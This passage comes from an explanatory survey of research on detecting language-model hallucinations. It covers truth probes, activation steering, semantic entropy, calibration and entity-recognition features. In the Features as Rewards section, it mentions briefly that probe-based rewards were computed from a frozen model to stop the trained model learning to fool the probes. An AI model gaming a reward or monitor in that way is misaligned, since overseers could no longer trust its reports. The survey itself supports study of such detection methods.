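Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier, a small neural network, on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts such as which cities are in which countries. Its accuracy averaged 71% on OPT-6.7b and 83% on LLaMA2-7b, where guessing would give about 50%. Prompting OPT with a few labelled examples and asking whether a statement was true gave only 54%. With LLaMA2, the classifier reached 92% on cities but 69% on chemical elements, perhaps because the model's training data contained less about elements.

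The classifier was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT had generated, reaching 64% at best. It labeled most of them true. Using some of the sentences to set a stricter threshold raised accuracy to 71%. A practical detector has to classify sentences like these, which are less clear-cut than ones made from a template.

Labels are a further limitation, because people can't label what they can't check. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that learns from unlabelled questions, contrast-consistent search. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each yes–no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they create one text $x_i^{+}$ that answers "Yes" and another $x_i^{-}$ that answers "No", and record the model's activations for both. They subtract the average "Yes" activation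 from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect which word is there. They then look for a direction whose probabilities $p$ minimise

$$L = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \big(p(x_i^{+}) - (1 - p(x_i^{-}))\big)^2 + \min\{p(x_i^{+}),\, p(x_i^{-})\}^2 \right].$$

The squared difference measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the loss includes the minimum to reward confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

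A probe that got every answer backwards could score just as well on this loss, so the method finds a direction but doesn't show which end is "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, though they also outline a way to choose without labels. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one option, and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels.

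In a more striking test, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, expecting models to imitate the errors. Most did not, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the same model's activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. In that case at least, the activations held better information than the answers. The method is not guaranteed to find truth, because the paired texts may differ more prominently in some other feature, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out.

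Marks and Tegmark tried to rule out features other than truth by testing probes on statements very different from those in training. In both LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, probes fitted only to comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95% accurate on sentences about the meanings of Spanish words. The probes also detected more than how likely the text was. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. Probes that Marks and Tegmark fitted to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets in which likely sentences tended to be false.

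### Moving the activations

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so Marks and Tegmark tested whether the truth direction affects what a model does by altering activations along it. They showed the model two statements about Spanish words, each labeled TRUE or FALSE, then a third for it to label. They added the truth direction to the activations around the end of the third statement when it was false, and subtracted the direction when the statement was true.

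They measured the result by the gap between the model's probabilities for TRUE and FALSE. If $D^{+}$ and $D^{-}$ are the average gaps for unaltered true and false statements, and $D^{-}_{*}$ is the gap for false statements after the change, the effect is

$$\frac{D^{-}_{*} - D^{-}}{D^{+} - D^{-}}.$$

An effect of zero means the change did nothing, and one means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction from sentences about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85 on false statements and, on the matching scale, 0.97 on true ones. The effects were 0.33 and 0.52 for logistic regression's direction and 0.31 and 0.73 for contrast-consistent search's, although all three kinds of probe classified the Spanish sentences about equally well, as we would expect from the two-dimensional example. A direction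 derived from geography changed the model's labels for statements about vocabulary, which is the best evidence in the paper that the model uses some general representation of truth.

In a control on the same model, a direction derived from likely and unlikely text, with no reference to truth, also had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because likelihood and truth are closely correlated in the Spanish sentences, but they list it as an open question. Some of the 0.85 effect may therefore come from something less specific than truth.

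Changing a model's verdict is also much easier than correcting its answers. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that moving activations along probe directions did not correct hallucinations in any of the seven models tested. This result need not contradict Marks and Tegmark's. Moving an activation towards "true" might lead a model to endorse "Brenda Johnston was born in Portland", but it can't supply a birthplace the model never learned.

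### Made-up names and dates in long answers

Chatbots often write several paragraphs that mix real and invented details, which are harder to label than short statements with one fact each. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that score each token as the model writes it. They looked for false entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text.

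Obeso and colleagues began with thousands of prompts about medicine, law, famous people and research topics, and had each model answer at length with as many specific details as possible. A stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, then picked out the entities in the answers, searched the web for each and marked it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". They counted everything except "Supported" as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail could be labelled a hallucination. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. When they planted 904 errors in text based on Wikipedia, the labelling process caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities they had not changed.

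The linear probe is a logistic regression on each token's activations at a layer about 95% of the way through the model. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. A second version adds LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained along with the probe. The adapters change the activations that the probe reads, so part of this version's advantage comes from changing the model.

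Obeso and colleagues compared the probes with two measures of uncertainty, among others. Token entropy is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and semantic entropy is the spread of meanings among several sampled answers. The AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B were:

| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
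| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The training data included no medical dialogues from HealthBench and no mathematics, so the probes had learned something broader than how to spot fake citations. The TriviaQA scores are inflated for every method, because the test kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. The uncertainty measures were also more competitive on TriviaQA for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, where token entropy scored 0.94 and the linear probe 0.92. The advantage of probes is clearest in long answers. LoRA probes on three other models, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on LongFact.

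A probe attached to one model also worked on text that another model had written. Its AUROC on that text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text, and larger models made better detectors. This is useful in practice, but it limits what we can conclude about grounding. A model that reads a finished text has no access to the activations that produced it, so much of what these probes detect must be how well a claim fits what the reading model has learned, not whether the writing model had a source for it.

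Obeso and colleagues don't consider the probes reliable enough for production. At a threshold that falsely flags 10% of real entities, the best probe for the 70B model caught 72% of the made-up ones on LongFact. In an answer with 80 real details and 20 made-up ones, that probe would flag 8 of the real ones and 14 or 15 of the made-up ones. They also had the model stop and decline to answer whenever a probe's score rose too high. Accuracy on the remaining questions improved, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

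### Larger models and practical use

*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* extends the approach to models with up to 405 billion parameters. Its probes performed about as well as methods that sample many answers, with up to a hundred times less computation. Probes seem to work on small models too. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) covers 25 models and reports AUROCs of at least 0.94 for Llama-3.1-8B on three benchmarks, and at least 0.87 for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. It found that good and bad answers differed mainly in their average activations, which a difference-of-means probe measures.

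Some of these scores are probably too high, because one of the three benchmarks is HaluEval. According to *PARALLAX* (2026), HaluEval puts correct and hallucinated answers in the same prompt, so wording alone can reveal which is false. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that linear probes scored within 0.01 of small neural networks in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, while no method based on repeated sampling scored above 0.55. Semantic entropy, one such sampling method, scored far higher in Obeso and colleagues' tests, so the choice of datasets may account for much of the gap between probes and sampling methods.

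*Detection Without Correction* again provides the most important contrary result. The model's confidence in its output beat the probes in every model with more than 410 million parameters, by up to 0.157. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. The paper argues that probes are useful because they can give a warning before the model starts its answer, whereas Obeso and colleagues' probes read the answer's tokens. A probe that reads only the question can't react to a specific error in the answer, such as a wrong date.

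In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to make a model hallucinate less. One probe on Gemma-3-12B finds factual claims in the model's text, and another estimates whether each is false. The model then has to maintain, retract or correct the doubtful claims, and further probes grade its attempts. The researchers used these grades as training rewards. They computed them from a frozen copy of the original model to keep the model from learning to fool the probes.

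The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Training accounted for 10 percentage points of this, and the corrections themselves for 13. The other 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which reduced hallucinations in the rest of the answer. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.94 in validation. In use, 85% to 88% of the claims it flagged were false, but it caught only 56% to 61% of the false claims. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, both labelled the training examples and judged the final results, so any systematic errors it made would affect both. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini as the source of rewards for 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

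Published examples of truth probes in commercial products are hard to find. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes a detector meant for production, but it looks only for answers that contradict data a software tool has just supplied, so it has a source to check them against. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses internal states for a similar task. A separate model reads an answer based on a supplied passage, and a logistic probe on that model's activations estimates whether the answer is faithful to the passage. The probe adds less than half a millisecond to the model's reading time.

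### What supporters of truth probes claim

The weaker claim is that activations contain information about whether a statement is true, and that a simple classifier can extract it with little extra computation while the model runs. The results above support this well, at least for models and questions like those tested. Marks and Tegmark make a stronger claim, that large enough models represent truth along a direction and that this direction influences their output. The evidence for that comes mainly from simple, uncontroversial sentences and one family of models. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't separate truth from closely related properties, such as being commonly believed, and probes often do worse on kinds of statement they weren't trained on.

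Supporters claim that the activations are a good guide to truth, because models learned from text that is mostly accurate about many subjects. They don't have to claim that truth is a property of the internal state, which stays the same when someone corrects a birth certificate. They also don't claim to have done without outside information. Azaria and Mitchell took their labels from tables of facts, and Obeso and colleagues and Prasad and colleagues took theirs from web searches. Contrast-consistent search avoids labels during fitting, but Burns and colleagues still used them to decide which end of the direction meant "true". A proof for an idealised setting shows that a general detector needs examples labelled as errors.

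A finished probe no longer needs these sources, but they determine what it measures. Obeso and colleagues' labels record only whether a web search supports a detail, so a probe trained on them is trained to treat a lucky guess the same as a fact the model had learned.

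## The view that confabulation shows up as uncertainty

Truth probes learn from labels that someone had to check against the world. Another family of detectors needs no such labels because it measures how uncertain the model is about its answer. These detectors rely on the idea that a model making something up could as easily have said something else. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston might say she was born in Portland on one run and in Denver on the next, but it will keep answering "Honolulu" for Barack Obama because its training data favour that answer so heavily.

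If this view is right, uncertainty shows that a claim lacks grounds more than that it is false. Correct and wrong guesses come from the same spread of possible answers, so the detector should flag both. It should not flag the myth that humans use only 10% of their brain, because a model may have learned that myth thoroughly.

### Token probability and calibration

The cheapest measure of uncertainty is the probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. The probability of a whole answer is a product, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Researchers therefore often use the average log-probability of the answer's $T$ tokens:

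$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

If each token in a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.35, which is lower than that of a one-token answer with a probability of 0.5. But the ten-token answer has a higher average log-probability (−0.11, against −0.69), so it counts as more certain by that measure.

We can take such numbers at face value only if the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for other percentages. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tested three early models, T5, BART and GPT-2, and found them poorly calibrated on factual questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reported that larger models were well calibrated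 on multiple-choice and true–false questions, provided the questions were suitably formatted.

Kalai and colleagues explain why training on text should have this effect. If a model's high probabilities were systematically too high, scaling them down would improve its predictions of the training text, so training should already have made that correction. The argument applies only to base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated as a base model and less so after reinforcement learning.

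Even a calibrated token probability mixes uncertainty about what to say with uncertainty about how to say it. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.4, "It's Paris" 0.35 and "The capital of France is Paris" 0.25. No single phrasing has a probability above 0.4, but together they give Paris a probability of 1.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues avoided the problem of wording by having the model assess a finished answer. A new prompt shows the model the question and its own answer, and asks whether the answer is true. The measure, known as P(True), comes from the probabilities of the next token and not from any confidence that the model states in words. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, a study of financial questions, adds up the probabilities of the different spellings of "True" and "False" and compares the totals:

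$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_{\text{True}}}{p_{\text{True}} + p_{\text{False}}}.$$

If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "True" and 0.2 to "False", P(True) is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) worked on a wide range of tasks and improved with model size.

They also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. The estimates partly generalized to new kinds of tasks but were less well calibrated there. The estimates also rose when the prompt included relevant source material, as a measure of grounding should.

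### Semantic entropy

Repeated sampling tests directly whether the model could have said something else. In its simplest form, the researcher asks the same question several times and counts how many answers agree with the first. Semantic entropy takes account of how the remaining answers are spread. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in *Nature* the following year. It has three steps:

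1. Sample several answers to the question, typically ten, at a setting that allows them to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which a separate language model judges. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" entails "The Eiffel Tower is in France", but the reverse does not hold, so they go in different groups.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is.

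In principle, the probability of a meaning $C$ is the total probability of every string that expresses it:

$$p(C \mid x) = \sum_{s \in C} p(s \mid x).$$

There are far too many strings to add up, so the discrete version of the method uses each group's share of the sample instead. If $n_k$ of the $N$ answers fall in group $k$, and there are $K$ groups,

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N} \log \frac{n_k}{N}.$$

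Suppose a model answers the question about Brenda Johnston with Portland six times, Denver three times and Leeds once. The three groups contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23 to the entropy, which totals about 0.90 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). Ten different cities would give the maximum of 2.30. Ten identical answers give 0, whether they all correctly say Obama was born in Honolulu or all wrongly say Chicago.

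Low semantic entropy means that a model's sampled answers agree in meaning. That agreement could come from a fact in the training data, a popular error or a tendency of the model, so *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, goes too far in taking low entropy to suggest "factual grounding". The model that groups the answers can't separate these cases, because it compares the answers' meanings with one another and not with the facts.

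The entropy measure has to be adapted for long answers, because no two of them will mean exactly the same thing. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores one claim at a time. It sorts 25 further answers to the same prompt by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy over those three groups. If a model invents a detail that none of the 25 answers mentions, they all fall in the "neither" group, so the detail scores 0, the same as a detail that they all repeat.

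Sampling also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to generate five to ten extra answers for each question. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) used Bayesian statistics to get the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average, but its method still needs several answers per question.

### Predicting semantic entropy from one pass

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, asked whether the activations behind a single answer indicate how much other answers to the same question would vary in meaning. For each question, they recorded the model's activations for its most likely answer, then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They divided the entropies into high and low groups, choosing the threshold that made the values within each group as similar as possible, and trained a logistic probe to predict the group from the activations.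 The labels come from the sampled answers, so training doesn't require checking whether any answer is true. Once trained, the probe needs no further samples.

On models such as Llama-2, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, the probes predicted whether entropy was high or low with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. They did nearly as well when applied to the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Some of the highest scores were on biomedical questions, probably because many of those questions ask for a yes or a no. This limits how much the answers can vary, and a probe could score well by recognising the format.

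A further experiment by Kossen and colleagues is harder to explain away. They added passages to trivia questions so that the answers were easy to find. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although it had not been trained on prompts with passages, so giving the model a source changed its internal state in a way the probe could detect.

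Kossen and colleagues then used the same probes to detect wrong answers and compared them with probes trained on correctness. The two performed about equally well on questions like those in their training data. On datasets not used to train either, the entropy probes did better in every model, by 0.02 to 0.11 AUROC. Sampling ten answers and computing the entropy directly worked better still.

They suggest this is because uncertainty is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the world. A probe for correctness may have to rely on clues specific to one dataset, such as which subjects the model is good at, and these clues can fail on other datasets. The result doesn't show that uncertainty is the better guide to grounding, since Kossen and colleagues, too, scored their detectors on correctness.

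### Ignorance and questions with many good answers

A model may also vary its answers because a question has several correct ones. If asked three times to name a city in France, it could answer Paris, Lyon and Nice, which would give high semantic entropy even though every answer is right. Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if it comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric if more knowledge would not remove it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives a fair coin as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, since no amount of training data would improve on a forecast of 50% heads.

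In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty inside a model. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, so a model that is uncertain about the next word lacks knowledge, and its uncertainty is epistemic. "Vänern is" has many right continuations, so even a model that knows about the lake would have aleatoric uncertainty. The true probabilities for ordinary text are unknown, so they used a larger model as a stand-in. Where LLaMA-7B was uncertain about the next token and LLaMA-65B was confident, they counted the smaller model's uncertainty as epistemic. Where both were uncertain, they counted it as aleatoric.

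They trained probes on the small model's activations to predict which case applied. The two models tend to be uncertain in the same places, so a probe could do well by measuring only the small model's uncertainty. To prevent this, they trained separate probes on tokens for which that uncertainty was almost the same. They also balanced the preceding tokens because, for example, a full stop usually leaves the next word open. The probes' AUROC was above 0.9 on Wikipedia articles written after the models' training, and above 0.8 when probes trained on Wikipedia were tested on code. These scores come from an easier version of the task, which leaves out tokens where the large model was only moderately confident.

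They also tried a method that requires no training and tests how readily the small model copies. It shows the model a prompt completed with one of the model's own candidate answers, then repeats the prompt. If the model lacks the fact, it should tend to repeat the answer it has just seen, but if the prompt leaves the answer open, it should remain uncertain. This worked better than chance but less well than the probes.

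So a model's activations carry some information about why it is uncertain. But the labels are wrong in the case that matters most for confabulation. A larger model probably has no information about Brenda Johnston either, so both models would be uncertain about her birthplace and the scheme would label the question open, although it has only one answer. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in the large model's knowledge add errors to their labels.

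### Why models guess

A model may name a date or a city even when its probabilities show that it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues trace this first to how base models learn, and then to how developers test models.

Their argument about learning compares producing valid statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, such as wrong birthdays. Any language model can take the test if we count a statement as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share it misclassifies and $\text{err}$ the share of errors in the text it generates. Then

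$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta,$$

where $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous responses, and $\delta$ measures poor calibration. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". A well-calibrated model that misclassified 30% of birthday statements would therefore generate errors at least 59% of the time.

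Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. To estimate how many are unseen, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample indicates how much remains unseen. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier version of the result, which did not account for "I don't know" as an answer. The later paper stresses that errors are avoidable. A system that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would not be calibrated to its training text.

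Further training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question, with one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a mistake. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects

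$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive exactly when $p > t$. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, and a model that is 80% sure should decline.

Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) asked 14 models 3,000 questions about things they had no good way of knowing, such as invented entities and events after their training. The models scored between 0.31 and 0.81 on a combined measure of restraint and calibration that runs from 0 to 1. Models that declined more often were not reliably better calibrated when they did answer.

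For facts without a pattern, this account strongly supports the uncertainty view. A calibrated model spreads its probability over many dates, and a made-up birthday is one draw from that spread. But Kalai and colleagues also attribute some errors to falsehoods in the training data and to tasks that a model handles badly, and neither cause has to involve uncertainty.

### Answer length and grading

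Later tests have been less favourable to uncertainty measures. Semantic entropy did much worse than linear probes in Obeso and colleagues' tests on long answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) found that answer length often detected hallucinations at least as well as more sophisticated methods, because hallucinated answers tended to be longer. A detector that adds up log-probabilities without averaging them automatically gives long answers low scores, so some of its success may come from measuring length.

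The length of an answer can also distort grading. Many tests of short answers use the F1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores about 0.33, because F1 scoring ignores "the" and only one of the remaining five words matches. A grader that requires a score of at least 0.5 would mark this correct answer wrong, and a detector that merely flagged long answers would get credit for finding an error. Kossen and colleagues used F1 only when they had told the model to be brief, and used GPT-4 to grade full-sentence answers.

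Strict grading can make uncertainty measures look worse too, because it can mark confident correct answers as wrong. Wang had models calculate figures from company filings. On one benchmark, FinQA, 58% to 61% of the correct answers matched the reference only after a change of scale, usually because the model gave a percentage and the reference a decimal. Wang counted these answers as correct, but estimated that 4% to 6% of the labels were still wrong.

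Wang sampled eight further answers to each question and called an answer confident if all eight agreed with it. Even with careful grading, between 15% and 23% of the confident answers on FinQA were wrong. The AUROCs below are for detecting wrong answers, first among all answers and then among the confident ones. The best output measure is either token probability or P(True), whichever did better.

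| Model | Unanimous answers | Agreement, all | P(True), all | Probe, all | Best output measure, unanimous | Probe, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Agreement among a model's answers beat the probe on Llama, whose answers varied freely, but did poorly on Qwen, whose answers seldom varied. Agreement can't distinguish between unanimous answers, and the other output measures were close to useless on them, while the probe kept most of its accuracy. For comparison, a probe on a copy of Qwen with random weights scored about 0.63 in a pilot test, presumably from surface features of the text. Probes trained on one of Wang's two financial benchmarks scored 0.07 to 0.16 lower on the other, where they usually did worse than the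 output measures.

These errors are not the best test of the uncertainty view, because the figures were in the prompt. In the largest group of confident errors, the model read the right figures and then miscalculated, which is different from inventing a claim without a source.

### Confident false answers

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) challenge this view most directly in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They looked for cases in which a model knows an answer, gives a different one, and is confident in it. They began with trivia questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, once with its most likely answer and five times with random sampling. They then asked the same questions in different settings. One prompt imitated a child asking for help with a school project, and another, with a few deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students preparing for a test.

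When the new prompt produced a wrong answer, Simhi and colleagues measured the model's certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. Instruction tuning increased certainty in wrong answers. About 20% of the base Mistral-7B model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

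Some of these errors could be grading mistakes, so Simhi and colleagues discarded any wrong answer that resembled the right one, which removed 10% to 45% of the errors. The remaining errors do not appear to be random. For Llama on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions that produced a confident error under either prompt produced one under both, compared with under 4% for random selections of errors.

A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), also used more ordinary prompts. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but switched to the arctic fox when the prompt told it to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". After such changes, models gave wrong answers to about 4% to 14% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly, depending on the model and prompt. The share of confident errors was again substantial, at 9% to 43%.

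The follow-up also tested whether the models had the knowledge. Steering by adding the average difference between the activations of right and wrong answers corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions that the model had answered correctly before, but only 5% to 7% on questions that it had always got wrong. This is modest evidence that the answer was still available inside the model. It also shows that steering can correct some errors when there is an answer to recover, although it failed in *Detection Without Correction*.

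Activations may also help with the confident errors. A probe trained specifically on these errors did 1% to 5% better than general methods at reducing them. *Bold Claims or Self-Doubt?* (2025) trained a classifier on internal states to separate overconfident hallucinations from uncertain ones.

Defenders of semantic entropy reply that they never claimed it would catch such errors. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" only for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, and argue that different kinds of error may have different mechanisms. In the University of Oxford's (2024) announcement of the *Nature* paper, Farquhar said of a model's consistent mistakes that "this new method won't catch that", and described confident, systematic failures as the most dangerous.

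The reply is a fair description of the method, but accepting it means giving up part of the view. When a model can give the right answer but confidently gives a wrong one, the wrong answer may well have no suitable source. It would then be a confabulation in the broader sense, even though the model showed little uncertainty. The narrower definition may cover such errors too. Farquhar and colleagues call an answer arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details, and a child's tone or a request for accuracy should be irrelevant to a trivia question. Yet the models gave the right answer six times out of six under one prompt and a wrong one under another. Sampling across several wordings might therefore expose errors that sampling from one prompt misses, though it would take more compute.

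That remedy would work less well for confident errors that recur under different prompts, and the 27% overlap shows that some do. It would not work at all for a learned falsehood that the model repeats however the question is phrased. An error that comes from a strong association, such as giving Chicago as Obama's birthplace, could be just as stable.

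## The view that internal states record recall and not truth

Truth probes, like uncertainty measures, often miss stable errors, such as the claim that Obama was born in Chicago. Some researchers think this is because a model's activations mainly record whether it is drawing on stored associations with the subject of the question. This recall signal usually accompanies truth, because much of what a model has learned about well-known subjects is true. But the signal is also present when those associations lead to a false answer.

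### How a model retrieves a fact

In 2023, Geva and colleagues divided a model's retrieval of a fact into three steps. Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the model first combines the tokens of the name in its early layers and adds what it has learned about him, such as his career, his family and the places he has lived. Each token takes information only from the tokens before it, so the words after the name don't affect this step, and "Barack Obama worked in the city of" produces exactly the same activations at his name.

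In the middle layers, attention carries some of this information to the last token of the prompt. Cheang and colleagues write what arrives at layer $\ell$ as

$$a^{\ell} = \sum_{k} \sum_{j} A^{\ell,j}_{k} \, \big(x^{\ell-1}_{k} W^{\ell,j}_{V}\big) W^{\ell,j}_{O}.$$

Here $k$ runs over the tokens of the name and $j$ over the layer's attention heads, which are separate attention mechanisms that run in parallel. $A$ is the weight a head gives to a token, $x$ is the token's activation from the layer below, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine which parts of that activation the head passes on. In the upper layers, the model extracts the attribute the prompt calls for, which should be Honolulu.

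Researchers test this account by setting some of the weights $A$ to zero and measuring how the output changes. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) reports that when Geva and colleagues cut off the last token's access to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by 60%.

Recall can fail at different steps. For Brenda Johnston, the first step has almost nothing to add. In the Chicago error, the model has plenty of information about Obama and moves it to the right place, but extracts the wrong city.

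### Familiar names and the default refusal

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku declines a question. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. They found a circuit that is on by default and makes the model reply that it doesn't have enough information. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress this default, and the model answers. The unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate them, so the model declines. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features by hand, the model replied fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess.

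Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found something similar in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They scored each direction by the share of known entities that activated it minus the share of unknown ones, or the reverse. A direction active for 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85.

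They chose the directions whose lowest score across entity types was highest, which ruled out a direction that worked only for basketball players. One of these directions is active for LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Another is active for the made-up player Wilson Brown, *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions by adding them to its activations while it answered questions. Adding the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question about unknown entities, and could make it decline to give LeBron James's birthplace. Removing that direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it led the model to say that Wilson Brown was born on 1 August 1994. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

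The "unknown" direction also reduced the attention that later heads gave to the name, even when the entity was known, so it interferes with the second step of recall. Ferrando and colleagues found these directions in the base model, yet the same directions controlled refusals in the chat model. Training on ordinary text therefore seems to be enough for a model to recognize familiar names, and later training connects that recognition to refusals.

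But a model can recognise a subject without having learned the fact in question. Anthropic found that some hallucinations arise when a name is familiar enough to suppress the model's default refusal, but the model has learned nothing else about the person and produces something plausible. A detector built on these features would also score "Honolulu" and "Chicago" the same, since both answers are about Obama. Ferrando and colleagues looked separately for a direction that predicts an error. The best one in the chat model Gemma 2B had an AUROC of 0.73 just before the answer began.

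### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

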